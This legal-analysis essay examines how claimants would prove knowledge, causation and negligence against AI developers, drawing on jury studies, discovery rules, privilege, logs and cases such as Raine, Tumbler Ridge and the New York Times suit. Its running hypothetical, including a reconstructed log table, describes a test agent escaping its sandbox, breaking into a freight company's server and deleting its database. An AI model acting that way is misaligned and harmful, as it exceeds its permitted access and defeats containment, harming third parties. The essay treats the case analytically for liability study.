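Viscusi (2000) gave car accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically weighed risks against costs. Companies also fared worse if their analysis put a higher value on a human life, perhaps because jurors took that figure as a starting point for the award. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, was not surprised by these results, given the uproar after Ford used a similar analysis to reject an $11 safety change to its Pinto.

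Suppose the developer in the $200 billion example adopts the comprehensive regime, which leaves a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe and so an expected harm of $200 million. An engineer proposes a further safeguard that would eliminate the risk but cost $300 million. A manager writes down both figures, rejects the safeguard and releases the model. The decision is reasonable under the Hand test because the safeguard costs more than the expected harm it would prevent.

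After a catastrophe, the same memo would look terrible. It would prove the manager knew about the risk, leaving only the question of whether taking it was justified. Jurors who have seen $200 billion in damage may doubt that the chance was ever as low as 0.1 percent, and may be appalled that anyone put a price on preventing it. Some might even find intent rather than recklessness. Ginther and colleagues describe an experiment by Mueller, Solan and Darley (2012) about an employer whose worker is electrocuted during a repair. Even when the employer had thought the chance of injury was only 3 percent, 35 percent of people in the reckless condition said it had acted intentionally.

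The advice from Cohen and colleagues to document risk assessments may therefore work better with a prosecutor or a judge than with a jury. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, found that the size of awards also depended on how the company's analysis was presented at trial. But in a second experiment, mock jurors did not follow model instructions meant to produce efficient awards, so a better instruction from the judge may not protect the developer. Such reactions from jurors give lawyers another reason to keep risks out of writing. A statute could counter this by requiring the assessment and barring punitive damages based solely on its existence.

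### When a doctor follows an AI system

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an online experiment with 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommends standard or nonstandard treatment, a doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. When the system recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care were not similarly protected.

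People therefore did not treat relying on AI as careless in itself. But the defendant was a doctor who made the final decision, not the company that built the system. In the freight company's case nobody approved the break-in, so jurors would have to consider the developer's earlier choices about how to test and contain its agent. The medical experiment gives little guidance on how harshly they would judge those choices.

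### From short stories to trials

A trial differs from these experiments in ways that could make jurors' judgments better or worse. The stories in *Sorting Guilty Minds* were about 73 words long, while jurors in a suit against a frontier developer might hear weeks of evidence, with each side's experts disputing the other's. The participants also decided alone. Deliberation might correct a juror who confuses recklessness with knowledge, or it might spread the confusion to other jurors.

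John is also one person, and researchers usually told participants in the sorting experiments what he was thinking. A jury in an AI case would have to use messages and test results to work out what several employees knew, then decide whether one employee's knowledge counts against a manager who never received it. For these reasons, the percentages are a poor guide to how often developers would lose. They are more useful for comparing rules, since the same people in the same conditions found some distinctions much harder than others.

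### Where to put the line

Confusing two states of mind matters only if it changes who is liable. The table below regroups the 2014 sorting results with the improved definitions to show how often people put John on the wrong side of each possible threshold for liability.

| Liability starts at | John was just below the line, but people put him above it | John was just above the line, but people put him below it |
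|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 7% | 20% |
| Knowledge | 42% | 39% |
| Recklessness | 27% | 11% |
| Negligence | 23% | 10% |

People made by far the most errors at the knowledge line, around 40 percent in both directions. They did better at the recklessness line, which Illinois's SB 3444 uses. They seldom excused John when he was reckless but often condemned him when he was merely negligent, so jurors might give developers less protection than the bill's text provides. The bottom row is a weaker guide to ordinary negligence suits, because the experiment defined negligence as a gross departure from reasonable care.

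People also distinguish recklessness from negligence less reliably when they have to infer what someone was thinking. In the 2018 experiments, participants given only circumstantial evidence put 36 percent of negligent defendants at recklessness or above and 32 percent of reckless ones below it. The researchers had deliberately made those stories ambiguous, so many of these answers were defensible, but a real case could easily be just as ambiguous.

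Drafters should therefore avoid making liability, or the size of a penalty, depend on whether a developer knew of a danger or only recognised a serious risk. The False Claims Act avoids much of this problem by counting reckless disregard as a form of knowledge, and an AI statute could do the same.

Copying the researchers' improved definition of recklessness into a statute would be a mistake, because they also removed the word "unjustified". This was harmless in their experiment, where John never had a good excuse. But a frontier developer that publishes a safety framework has usually already acknowledged a substantial risk, so without that word almost any release could count as reckless, including one that most people would have approved beforehand. A statute needs to keep the word and specify what would justify the risk, such as particular tests and safeguards, so that jurors do not have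 to decide that themselves after a disaster.

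## Company documents and the proof of knowledge

Unlike most participants in the sorting experiments, jurors have to infer what a developer's staff knew from what they wrote and did at the time and what they admit under oath. The claimant has to get most of this evidence from the developer.

### Getting the documents

Discovery in US federal courts covers relevant, unprivileged material, but each request has to be proportionate to the case. The freight company could ask for the sandbox's test reports, staff messages about the connecting software, and the approval for the run. With $600,000 at stake, it would be unlikely to get years of email from hundreds of employees. The same limit applies to AI developers' own requests. In a copyright suit, a judge refused OpenAI's request for material from a parallel case against Meta because he doubted that the request was proportional to OpenAI's needs,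 according to Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight*.

The claimant's lawyers can also take depositions, in which they question a particular employee or the company itself under oath before trial. In a corporate deposition, the claimant lists the topics, and the company has to choose a witness and prepare that person to testify about whatever it knows or can reasonably find out. The witness cannot simply reply that another team handled the matter. This helps an outsider such as the freight company, which doesn't know which engineer to ask.

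Discovery often starts slowly, but a judge can speed it up. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that former Apple employees had taken trade secrets there. On 13 October the judge ordered OpenAI and the other defendants to answer a limited set of requests on a faster schedule and allowed depositions of three individuals and of the company, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports. He called Apple's concerns about preserving some evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*, but did not decide whether the allegations were true. The freight company could make a similar request if it had reason to fear that the developer would delete its records.

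Courts can move even faster when someone may be in danger. In April a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge required the company to give her lawyers his chat logs within eight days of the date she sued, according to dates in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

A developer generally cannot withhold a document just because it contains trade secrets. Instead, the judge issues a protective order that limits who may read it, often to the other side's outside lawyers and experts. The claimant can then use the document, but other victims may never hear of it. The document is harder to keep secret once a party files it in court. In California's federal courts, a party that wants to seal papers filed with an important motion must usually give compelling reasons.

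### Privilege and deleted messages

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court confirmed that the privilege covers what employees tell their company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer emails the developer's lawyer about the flaw, the freight company may be unable to read the email, but it can still ask the engineer under oath whether she knew about the flaw before the test.

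Copying a lawyer into an engineering discussion does not make it privileged, although companies sometimes label documents as if it did. In the social media litigation, a federal judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents again, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The plaintiffs' lawyers had alleged a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the shorthand for withheld documents. The order required only a new review, so the abuse remains an allegation.

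A developer might also have its lawyers commission the investigation after an incident, so that it can claim that the report is protected from disclosure. Capital One tried this after its 2019 data breach. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank would have commissioned a very similar one for business reasons anyway. An AI company that needs to find out how its agent escaped, at least to prevent another escape, would face the same argument.

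Once a party reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence. If it carelessly loses electronic records that nobody can replace, a federal judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge can tell jurors that they may assume the lost records were unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. The judge in *Epic Games v. Google* (2023) made this finding because Google had left employees to decide whether to save chats that were otherwise deleted after a day. These sanctions do little about records that a company deleted before it had reason to expect a suit. A developer that routinely erases its test transcripts after 30 days may have erased the relevant ones by the time a victim discovers the harm.

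### Choosing not to know

A company might hope to escape a knowledge requirement by making sure that nobody finds out. The doctrine of wilful blindness limits this tactic. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong manufacturer copied a French company's deep fryer from one it had bought abroad, which carried no US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that the evidence was enough to treat the manufacturer as knowing that its product infringed a patent. Under the Court's test, a defendant is wilfully blind if it

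1. believes there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
2. takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Wilful blindness is harder to prove than recklessness, which requires awareness of a substantial risk but doesn't require an effort to avoid confirming it. Suppose the engineer reports the connecting software as a likely way out, and her manager cancels the security check, writing "I'd rather not have that on file". That message could prove both parts of the test. If the manager had never thought about the software, the missing check might be negligent but would not be wilful blindness.

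Judges disagree about whether a general policy of avoiding knowledge can support a claim of wilful blindness. In *Motiva Patents v. Sony* (2019), a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss a claim that the phone maker HTC was wilfully blind because it told employees not to read other companies' patents. Other judges have found similar policies insufficient. An AI developer that refused to test for hacking skills might argue that it had no particular reason to think its model had them. That argument would be weak if the previous model had almost reached the company's own danger threshold for hacking, since staff would expect a stronger model to go further.

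### Adding up what employees know

In a large company, the knowledge needed to recognise a danger may be divided among several employees. Suppose one engineer knows that the connecting software has a flaw, and another knows that the agent probes every connection it finds. The manager who schedules the test knows neither fact. Courts generally treat what an employee learns in the course of the job as the company's knowledge, but they disagree about whether a claimant can combine what different employees know.

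The best-known case in favour of combining employees' knowledge is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so. Prosecutors also had to prove that the bank broke the law wilfully, and the court accepted evidence that the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

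Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argue in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) that later readers have made too much of *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), and that the case is better understood as one about wilful blindness. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected collective knowledge as proof under the False Claims Act. It reasoned that adding up what innocent employees knew would punish a company for something closer to constructive knowledge, which the Act does not cover.

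The D.C. court's approach seems right where a statute requires actual knowledge, because otherwise a company could be held to have known something that nobody in it had understood. Under negligence, the freight company can instead argue that a careful developer would have made sure the two engineers shared what they knew. A claimant who needs to prove knowledge should look for a meeting or message in which someone put the facts together.

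Automated monitoring widens the gap because AI developers store far more than their staff could read. If software flags a conversation and no employee opens it, a victim can argue that the company should have known about the danger but will struggle to show that anyone actually knew.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The Raine family alleges that OpenAI cut the planned safety testing of GPT-4o, the model their son used, from months to one week so that it could release the model before a rival's. According to Ramakrishnan, the plaintiff in a related suit alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board "with full knowledge that safety testing had been truncated". In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI says that GPT-4o passed thorough testing.

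Both accounts could be true, since a model can pass a shortened set of tests. The original schedule, the dates on the test reports and the messages about changing the plan could show whether OpenAI dropped any tests. To prove knowledge, the family would also need evidence that someone who approved the release understood what the missing tests might have found. A safety researcher's objection would be good evidence if the person who approved the release received it.

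In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The order lists *Raine* among them (Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The one-week allegation is still unproven.

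OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service and so falls outside product liability law. If the judge agrees, the families will rely more on their negligence claims, and therefore on records of what OpenAI's staff did and knew.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI has said that it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that she opened another, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Since the company accepts that it banned the account and gave no warning, the dispute is about how much danger its staff saw.

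British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in September 2026 over the failure to warn. It alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. Their accounts are enough for an allegation, but a newspaper's report of what employees said is usually inadmissible hearsay at trial. The province will want the written recommendations or testimony from the employees.

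Another complaint alleges two rejected recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI replies that its reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for telling the police. An employee could have recommended a warning even though the conversations fell short of that threshold. The main question would then be whether the threshold was reasonable, and the claimants could contest that without proving that anyone expected a shooting. Proof that senior staff expected violence and chose to say nothing would support a much more serious charge.

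The claimants also have to establish a duty to warn. US courts generally do not require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. OpenAI relies on this rule in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University and also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would find it harder to plead ignorance in the Tumbler Ridge cases because it had already judged the account dangerous enough to ban. It could still argue that it did not know who held the second account.

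Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled separately on whether the public could see the shooter's chat logs. She rejected OpenAI's request to seal all of them and ordered their release on 8 December with narrow redactions. She withheld conversations about weapons and explosives while the parties work out how to file them under seal. She did not rule on whether OpenAI was at fault.

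The logs can show what the shooter told ChatGPT and how it replied. To prove what OpenAI's staff understood, the claimants also need to know which conversations the reviewers read in June 2025 and what they told their superiors.

### Internal research in the social media trials

Juries have already considered a company's internal research in suits over social media. By the end of 2025, the federal litigation alone involved thousands of claims by families, school districts, attorneys general and Native American tribes, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026*. Many allege that the platforms were addictive by design and harmed children's mental health.

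The first Los Angeles trial concerned a young woman known in court as K.G.M. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in designing or running their platforms and in failing to warn about the dangers. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal.

K.G.M.'s lawyers used internal studies and messages to argue that the companies knew young users struggled to stop and kept the features that held their attention. Constructive knowledge was enough for the failure-to-warn claim. Evidence of actual knowledge mattered more for punitive damages, which required clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud. Conscious disregard of users' safety can count as malice. The jury was convinced, but its verdict does not show which documents persuaded it. The jurors also heard Meta's chief executive,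 Mark Zuckerberg, testify in person.

The day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. The state used internal documents to argue that Meta's public assurances about child safety did not match its own staff's findings. Internal evaluations would play much the same role in a case under California's SB 53 over a false statement about AI risk.

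Research on users in general cannot prove what harmed a particular person. Meta argued that K.G.M.'s troubles had other causes, and the companies and plaintiffs in the next trials have argued over whether jurors should hear about domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reports that when a lawyer for two of those plaintiffs asked to try their cases together, Meta's lawyer objected that they were "fundamentally different cases". Plaintiffs can reuse evidence of what a company knew, which makes later suits cheaper, but each must prove causation separately.

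OpenAI now faces some of the same opponents. Matthew Bergman's Social Media Victims Law Center is involved in the San Francisco cases. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, and many of their claims resemble those Meta settled in August, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

### The incentive not to test

If a company's own research can be used to prove that it knew of a danger, the company has a reason not to do the research. In a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Lawyers for US school districts allege that Meta then dropped the project and kept the results quiet. Meta says it stopped because the study's method was flawed.

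Legal scholars noticed the problem long before, in suits over toxic chemicals. Wendy Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that the law rewards manufacturers for not studying their products, because victims lose without scientific evidence that a chemical causes disease. Margaret Berger (1997), in *Eliminating General Causation*, explains why a company may rationally decide that testing and disclosure are against its interests. She proposes making companies liable for failing to investigate and disclose risks, without requiring victims to prove that the substance can cause their kind of illness.

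The argument fits some AI harms better than others. No study is needed to show that an agent can wipe a database. The question of whether long conversations with a chatbot make vulnerable people more likely to kill themselves is much closer to the chemical cases, because it takes research to answer, and the developer has the best data for that research.

Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive to avoid creating evidence against oneself may be especially strong in AI. Makers of cars and chemicals have it too, but regulators can make them test or report, and he sees no comparable regime for AI. California's SB 53 is an exception, but only for tests the developer has promised to run.

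In his view, strict liability would not remove the incentive and could strengthen it. Evidence of culpability would still expose a company to punitive damages, and evidence that its model can cause harm would hurt its case even more because the victim would have less to prove. He gives the example of a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If criminals use the published model in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to show which model was used, whereas a company that keeps the model on its own servers can log its use. Companies therefore benefit from choosing the riskier kind of release under either rule, because victims must prove causation. Under negligence, however, a jury could find the release itself careless.

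The size of the incentive depends on what happens in court to a developer that didn't test. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the connecting software has a flaw, and that any flaw will let the agent escape and do $600,000 of damage. A test that is certain to find the flaw costs $30,000, and a repair costs $50,000. If the developer finds a flaw and ignores it, the test report gives the freight company a 90 percent chance of winning. The last two columns show the developer's expected total cost, excluding punitive damages and legal costs, for two different assumptions about the freight company's chance of winning when there was no test.

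| Developer's choice | Expected spending on safety | Expected harm | Total if an untested developer loses 25% of the time | Total if it loses 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the test | $0 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Test, and repair any flaw | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Test, and ignore any flaw | $30,000 | $120,000 | $138,000 | $138,000 |

The developer will test for the flaw and repair it only if it would lose more than one in three cases by skipping the test. Its own test report hurts it only if the developer finds the flaw and doesn't fix it. A developer that expects to fix what it finds therefore has little to fear from testing, apart from the cost, as long as courts treat a missing test as evidence of carelessness.

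Developers are most tempted not to measure a flaw when nobody knows how to repair it, yet these are also the cases where the public has the most to gain from measurement. Developers can reduce a language model's tendency to give dangerous answers, for example, but they usually cannot eliminate it. A developer that measures the remaining risk has to hold the model back or release it with a written record of the danger.

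### When records help the developer

A developer also needs records to defend itself. In every suit Ramakrishnan found over a model's dangerous behaviour, the AI company claimed that it had taken reasonable precautions, not that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour. The company will need evidence of those precautions.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT invented an accusation against him. The court ruled for OpenAI on the ground that it had used reasonable care, citing its "industry-leading efforts" to reduce errors and its repeated warnings to users, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, so the case was easy for OpenAI to win.

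A company that relies on its tests at trial will usually have to let the other side examine them. Courts do not allow a party to present the favourable part of a privileged investigation and withhold the rest. The safest policy for a self-interested company is therefore to run only the tests it expects to pass and record them thoroughly. Those records could look like diligence to a jury that doesn't know which tests the company chose not to run.

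Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022) that a negligence trial can also inform regulators, journalists and customers who would otherwise never see the evidence, because the court has to examine how the defendant behaved. The social media trials are a good example. A strict liability case reveals less because the claimant need not show what the company did wrong. But any lawsuit can end early in a settlement, as *Garcia* did, and it can only reveal what the company recorded. Jacob and Shapira's argument seems strongest for a company that did not expect to be sued, because its employees wrote freely.

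### Evidence that lawyers change the record

There is some direct evidence that lawyers influence what technology companies record. In October 2025 a District of Columbia judge ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold certain communications about research on teenagers. She found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings to reduce the company's liability, and she applied the exception to privilege for communications that further a crime or fraud. Meta said the discussions were routine and that it had not destroyed any research.

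In the 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, Judge Amit Mehta criticised "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". He found that the company had trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create damaging evidence, and this affected their everyday messages. Google and Meta both build frontier models, but neither ruling concerned AI safety tests.

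Cybersecurity is a closer comparison. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people who deal with data breaches. It found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a final report or recommend improvements, for fear that a claimant would obtain what they wrote. Companies then had less information for preventing the next breach.

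An AI developer investigating an escaped agent would have similar reasons for caution, but public evidence is lacking that legal advice has stopped a developer from running or publishing a safety test. The San Francisco suits might provide some if discovery turns up a plan for a test that was never run. The reason for dropping the test could be harder to obtain, since a lawyer's advice about it would normally be privileged.

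## Usage logs and records of model behaviour

Lawyers have less influence over usage logs than over reports and emails, because software writes the logs automatically while a model runs. The developer still chooses what to log and how long to keep it. A complete log can establish what a model did and when, often to the second, which makes it good evidence of causation. It can also prove notice, meaning that the developer received information that should have alerted it to a danger. It is weaker evidence of whether the developer took reasonable care, because that depends mostly on what people decided before the model ran.

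### What a developer can record

| Record | Causation | Notice | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Prove what the model told a user, but not that the user acted on it | Strong if a person or a filter read them | Weak |
| Tool calls (commands an agent sends to other software) | Usually the best evidence of what an agent did | Strong if they include earlier attempts to escape | Weak |
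| Model version | Ties the act to a particular model | Strong if the same version had misbehaved before | Weak |
| System instructions (standing text the model receives before any user's message) | Help to show whether someone told the model to do it | Weak | Moderate, because people wrote them |
| Classifier flags (alerts from software that scans for dangerous use) | Weak | Strong evidence of what the developer should have known | Moderate if nobody looked at them |
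| Staff responses to flags | Show whether there was time to prevent the harm | Strong evidence of what someone actually knew | Moderate, because they show how fast staff acted but not how fast they should have |

A developer can replace the model behind a chatbot several times in a year without changing the product's name, so a claimant who knows only the name may overlook the model version and test the wrong one.

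### Reconstructing the escape

Suppose the developer in the running example kept all its records, and the freight company kept its server records. The two sets might look like this side by side.

| Time | Developer's log | Freight company's record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Test starts; instructions tell the agent to break into three practice machines | Nothing |
| 14:31 | Agent sends the connecting software a malformed request and gets a reply from the open internet | Nothing |
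| 14:33 | Monitoring software flags outside traffic | Nothing |
| 15:09 | Agent logs in to a booking server through a rented cloud machine | Login from an unfamiliar address |
| 15:22 | Agent sends a command to delete the database | Database deleted |
| 08:10 next day | An engineer opens the alert and stops the run | Nothing |

The entries for 15:09 and 15:22 prove that the agent wiped the records. Two companies' computers recorded the same login and the same command, so the developer could hardly blame another hacker. If the clocks differ by a few seconds, an expert can use the login to align them.

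Both sides can use the log on the question of notice. The developer had the information from 14:33, which supports constructive knowledge, but nobody at the company read it until the next morning. The instructions also help the developer because they show that the developer directed the agent at practice machines, not at the freight company.

The log would be most useful to a claimant who argues that the developer should have had someone watching. The deletion came 49 minutes after the alert, so an engineer on duty could have stopped the run in time. That connects the lapse to the harm, which is often the hardest part of causation. But the log cannot show that a careful developer would have put an engineer on duty, who approved the connection to the internet, or whether anyone had checked the software beforehand. The freight company needs messages, approvals and test reports to establish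 those facts.

### Where the reconstruction fails

The simplest failure is that the records are deleted. If the developer routinely erases old tool calls, half of the table may be gone before the freight company has traced the cloud machine. A developer that never opened the alert would have had no reason to stop the deletion, so poor monitoring can lead to the loss of the records needed to prove it.

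The developer may have no logs if a business customer was running the agent under a zero-retention contract. OpenAI tells customers with such contracts that it never keeps their prompts or its answers, so there would be no records for a court to order preserved. The customer may have its own logs, but the freight company would first have to find out who the customer was.

If the developer has retired the model version and deleted its weights, nobody can run the test again. The claimant can still use the original log to prove what the agent did, but can no longer check whether a different safeguard would have stopped the agent.

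Even with the weights, a second run may turn out differently, because developers usually have models choose among likely outputs partly at random. If an expert repeats the test 100 times and the agent escapes in three of them, the developer will call the real escape a freak event. The claimant can reply that an escape was likely if the developer had planned many runs, since at 3 percent per run, the chance of at least one escape in 100 runs is about 95 percent. But without the original log, a 3 percent rate is poor evidence that this agent, and not some other intruder, wiped the database.

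Open-weight models leave the largest gap in the evidence, because the only log of an attack would be on the computer of whoever ran the model, and that person would have good reason to delete it.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Courts have more experience with data from cars. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

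Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla and asked for the data the car had recorded around the time of the crash. Tesla said it did not have the data. According to an August 2025 report in the Washington Post, the plaintiffs then enlisted a hacker, who found the data on a chip from the car. Tesla later acknowledged that a copy had been on its servers all along, and said it had made an honest mistake. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that Autopilot had been steering and had not alerted the driver to take over.

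In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

The appeal was still pending in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has urged the appeals court to reject any duty to adopt non-standard safety features, according to its case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. This cap would cut punitive damages from $200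 million to about $128 million.

The crash data helped establish what the car did, but punitive damages in Florida require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. To prove that, the plaintiffs relied heavily on Tesla's decisions, arguing that the company let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Their lead lawyer also told jurors that the name Autopilot showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. The missing data probably made that argument more persuasive, since jurors heard that Tesla had failed to produce evidence it possessed.

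The plaintiffs could recover the data only because they had access to hardware from the car. The freight company has no such access, since the agent ran on the developer's machines. If the developer said it had no log, the company would have to question the developer's engineers under oath or ask the judge to order a search.

### The ChatGPT logs in the *New York Times* case

The largest known dispute over chatbot logs concerns copyright. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Other news organisations brought similar suits. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles.

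On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI moved for reconsideration on 15 May, according to a follow-up order from the Southern District of New York, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). The judge later clarified that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large businesses. OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended that September.

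The parties also argued over how many logs OpenAI should hand over. The news organisations proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and eventually agreed to 20 million. They selected these themselves from a list of metadata OpenAI had provided. The sample was random and covered consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

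In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected that people use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters, ask about their immigration status and manage their money, and that none of them was a party to the case. The news organisations themselves estimated that only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were likely to be relevant. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over the matches.

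District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found that Judge Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI's objection was serious, because a long conversation can identify someone even without a name. But its alternative would have required the news organisations to rely on OpenAI's own keyword search, which can miss an output that closely paraphrases an article.

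By then OpenAI had already produced a version with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. Judge Wang called it "unusable", and later in January the company supplied one with fewer redactions. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

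In July 2026 the news organisations suing OpenAI asked the court for sanctions against it (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued, kept deleting logs after the preservation order, and destroyed almost all logs from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs when it had already built tools to do so. OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The allegations remain unproven. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that in November the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could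 decide some or all of the claims without a trial.

The freight company would instead ask for the log of one test on one afternoon. A random sample can show how often a model misbehaves, which would help to prove notice, but it would almost certainly miss any one conversation among billions. The company's request would expose no user's private chats and would cost much less to meet. OpenAI compresses old conversations and can then search them only by limited details such as the date, which the freight company already knows.

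A developer could still make even a narrow request expensive by disputing whether the log exists or can be found. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the *Times* had spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies by July 2026, which is about 47 times what the freight company lost.

### Getting machine records admitted

Before jurors can see a log, the party offering it must authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what that party claims. The party can meet this standard under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the system that made the log and showing that the system produces accurate results.

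Since 2017, the US Federal Rules of Evidence have often let a party authenticate electronic records without calling a witness. Under Rule 902(13), the party can submit a qualified person's written certificate that a system produces accurate records. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for data copied from a device. The certifier usually compares the hash values of the original and the copy. These are short codes calculated from a file's contents, and they almost certainly differ if anyone has changed the file. The other side gets advance notice and can challenge the certificate.

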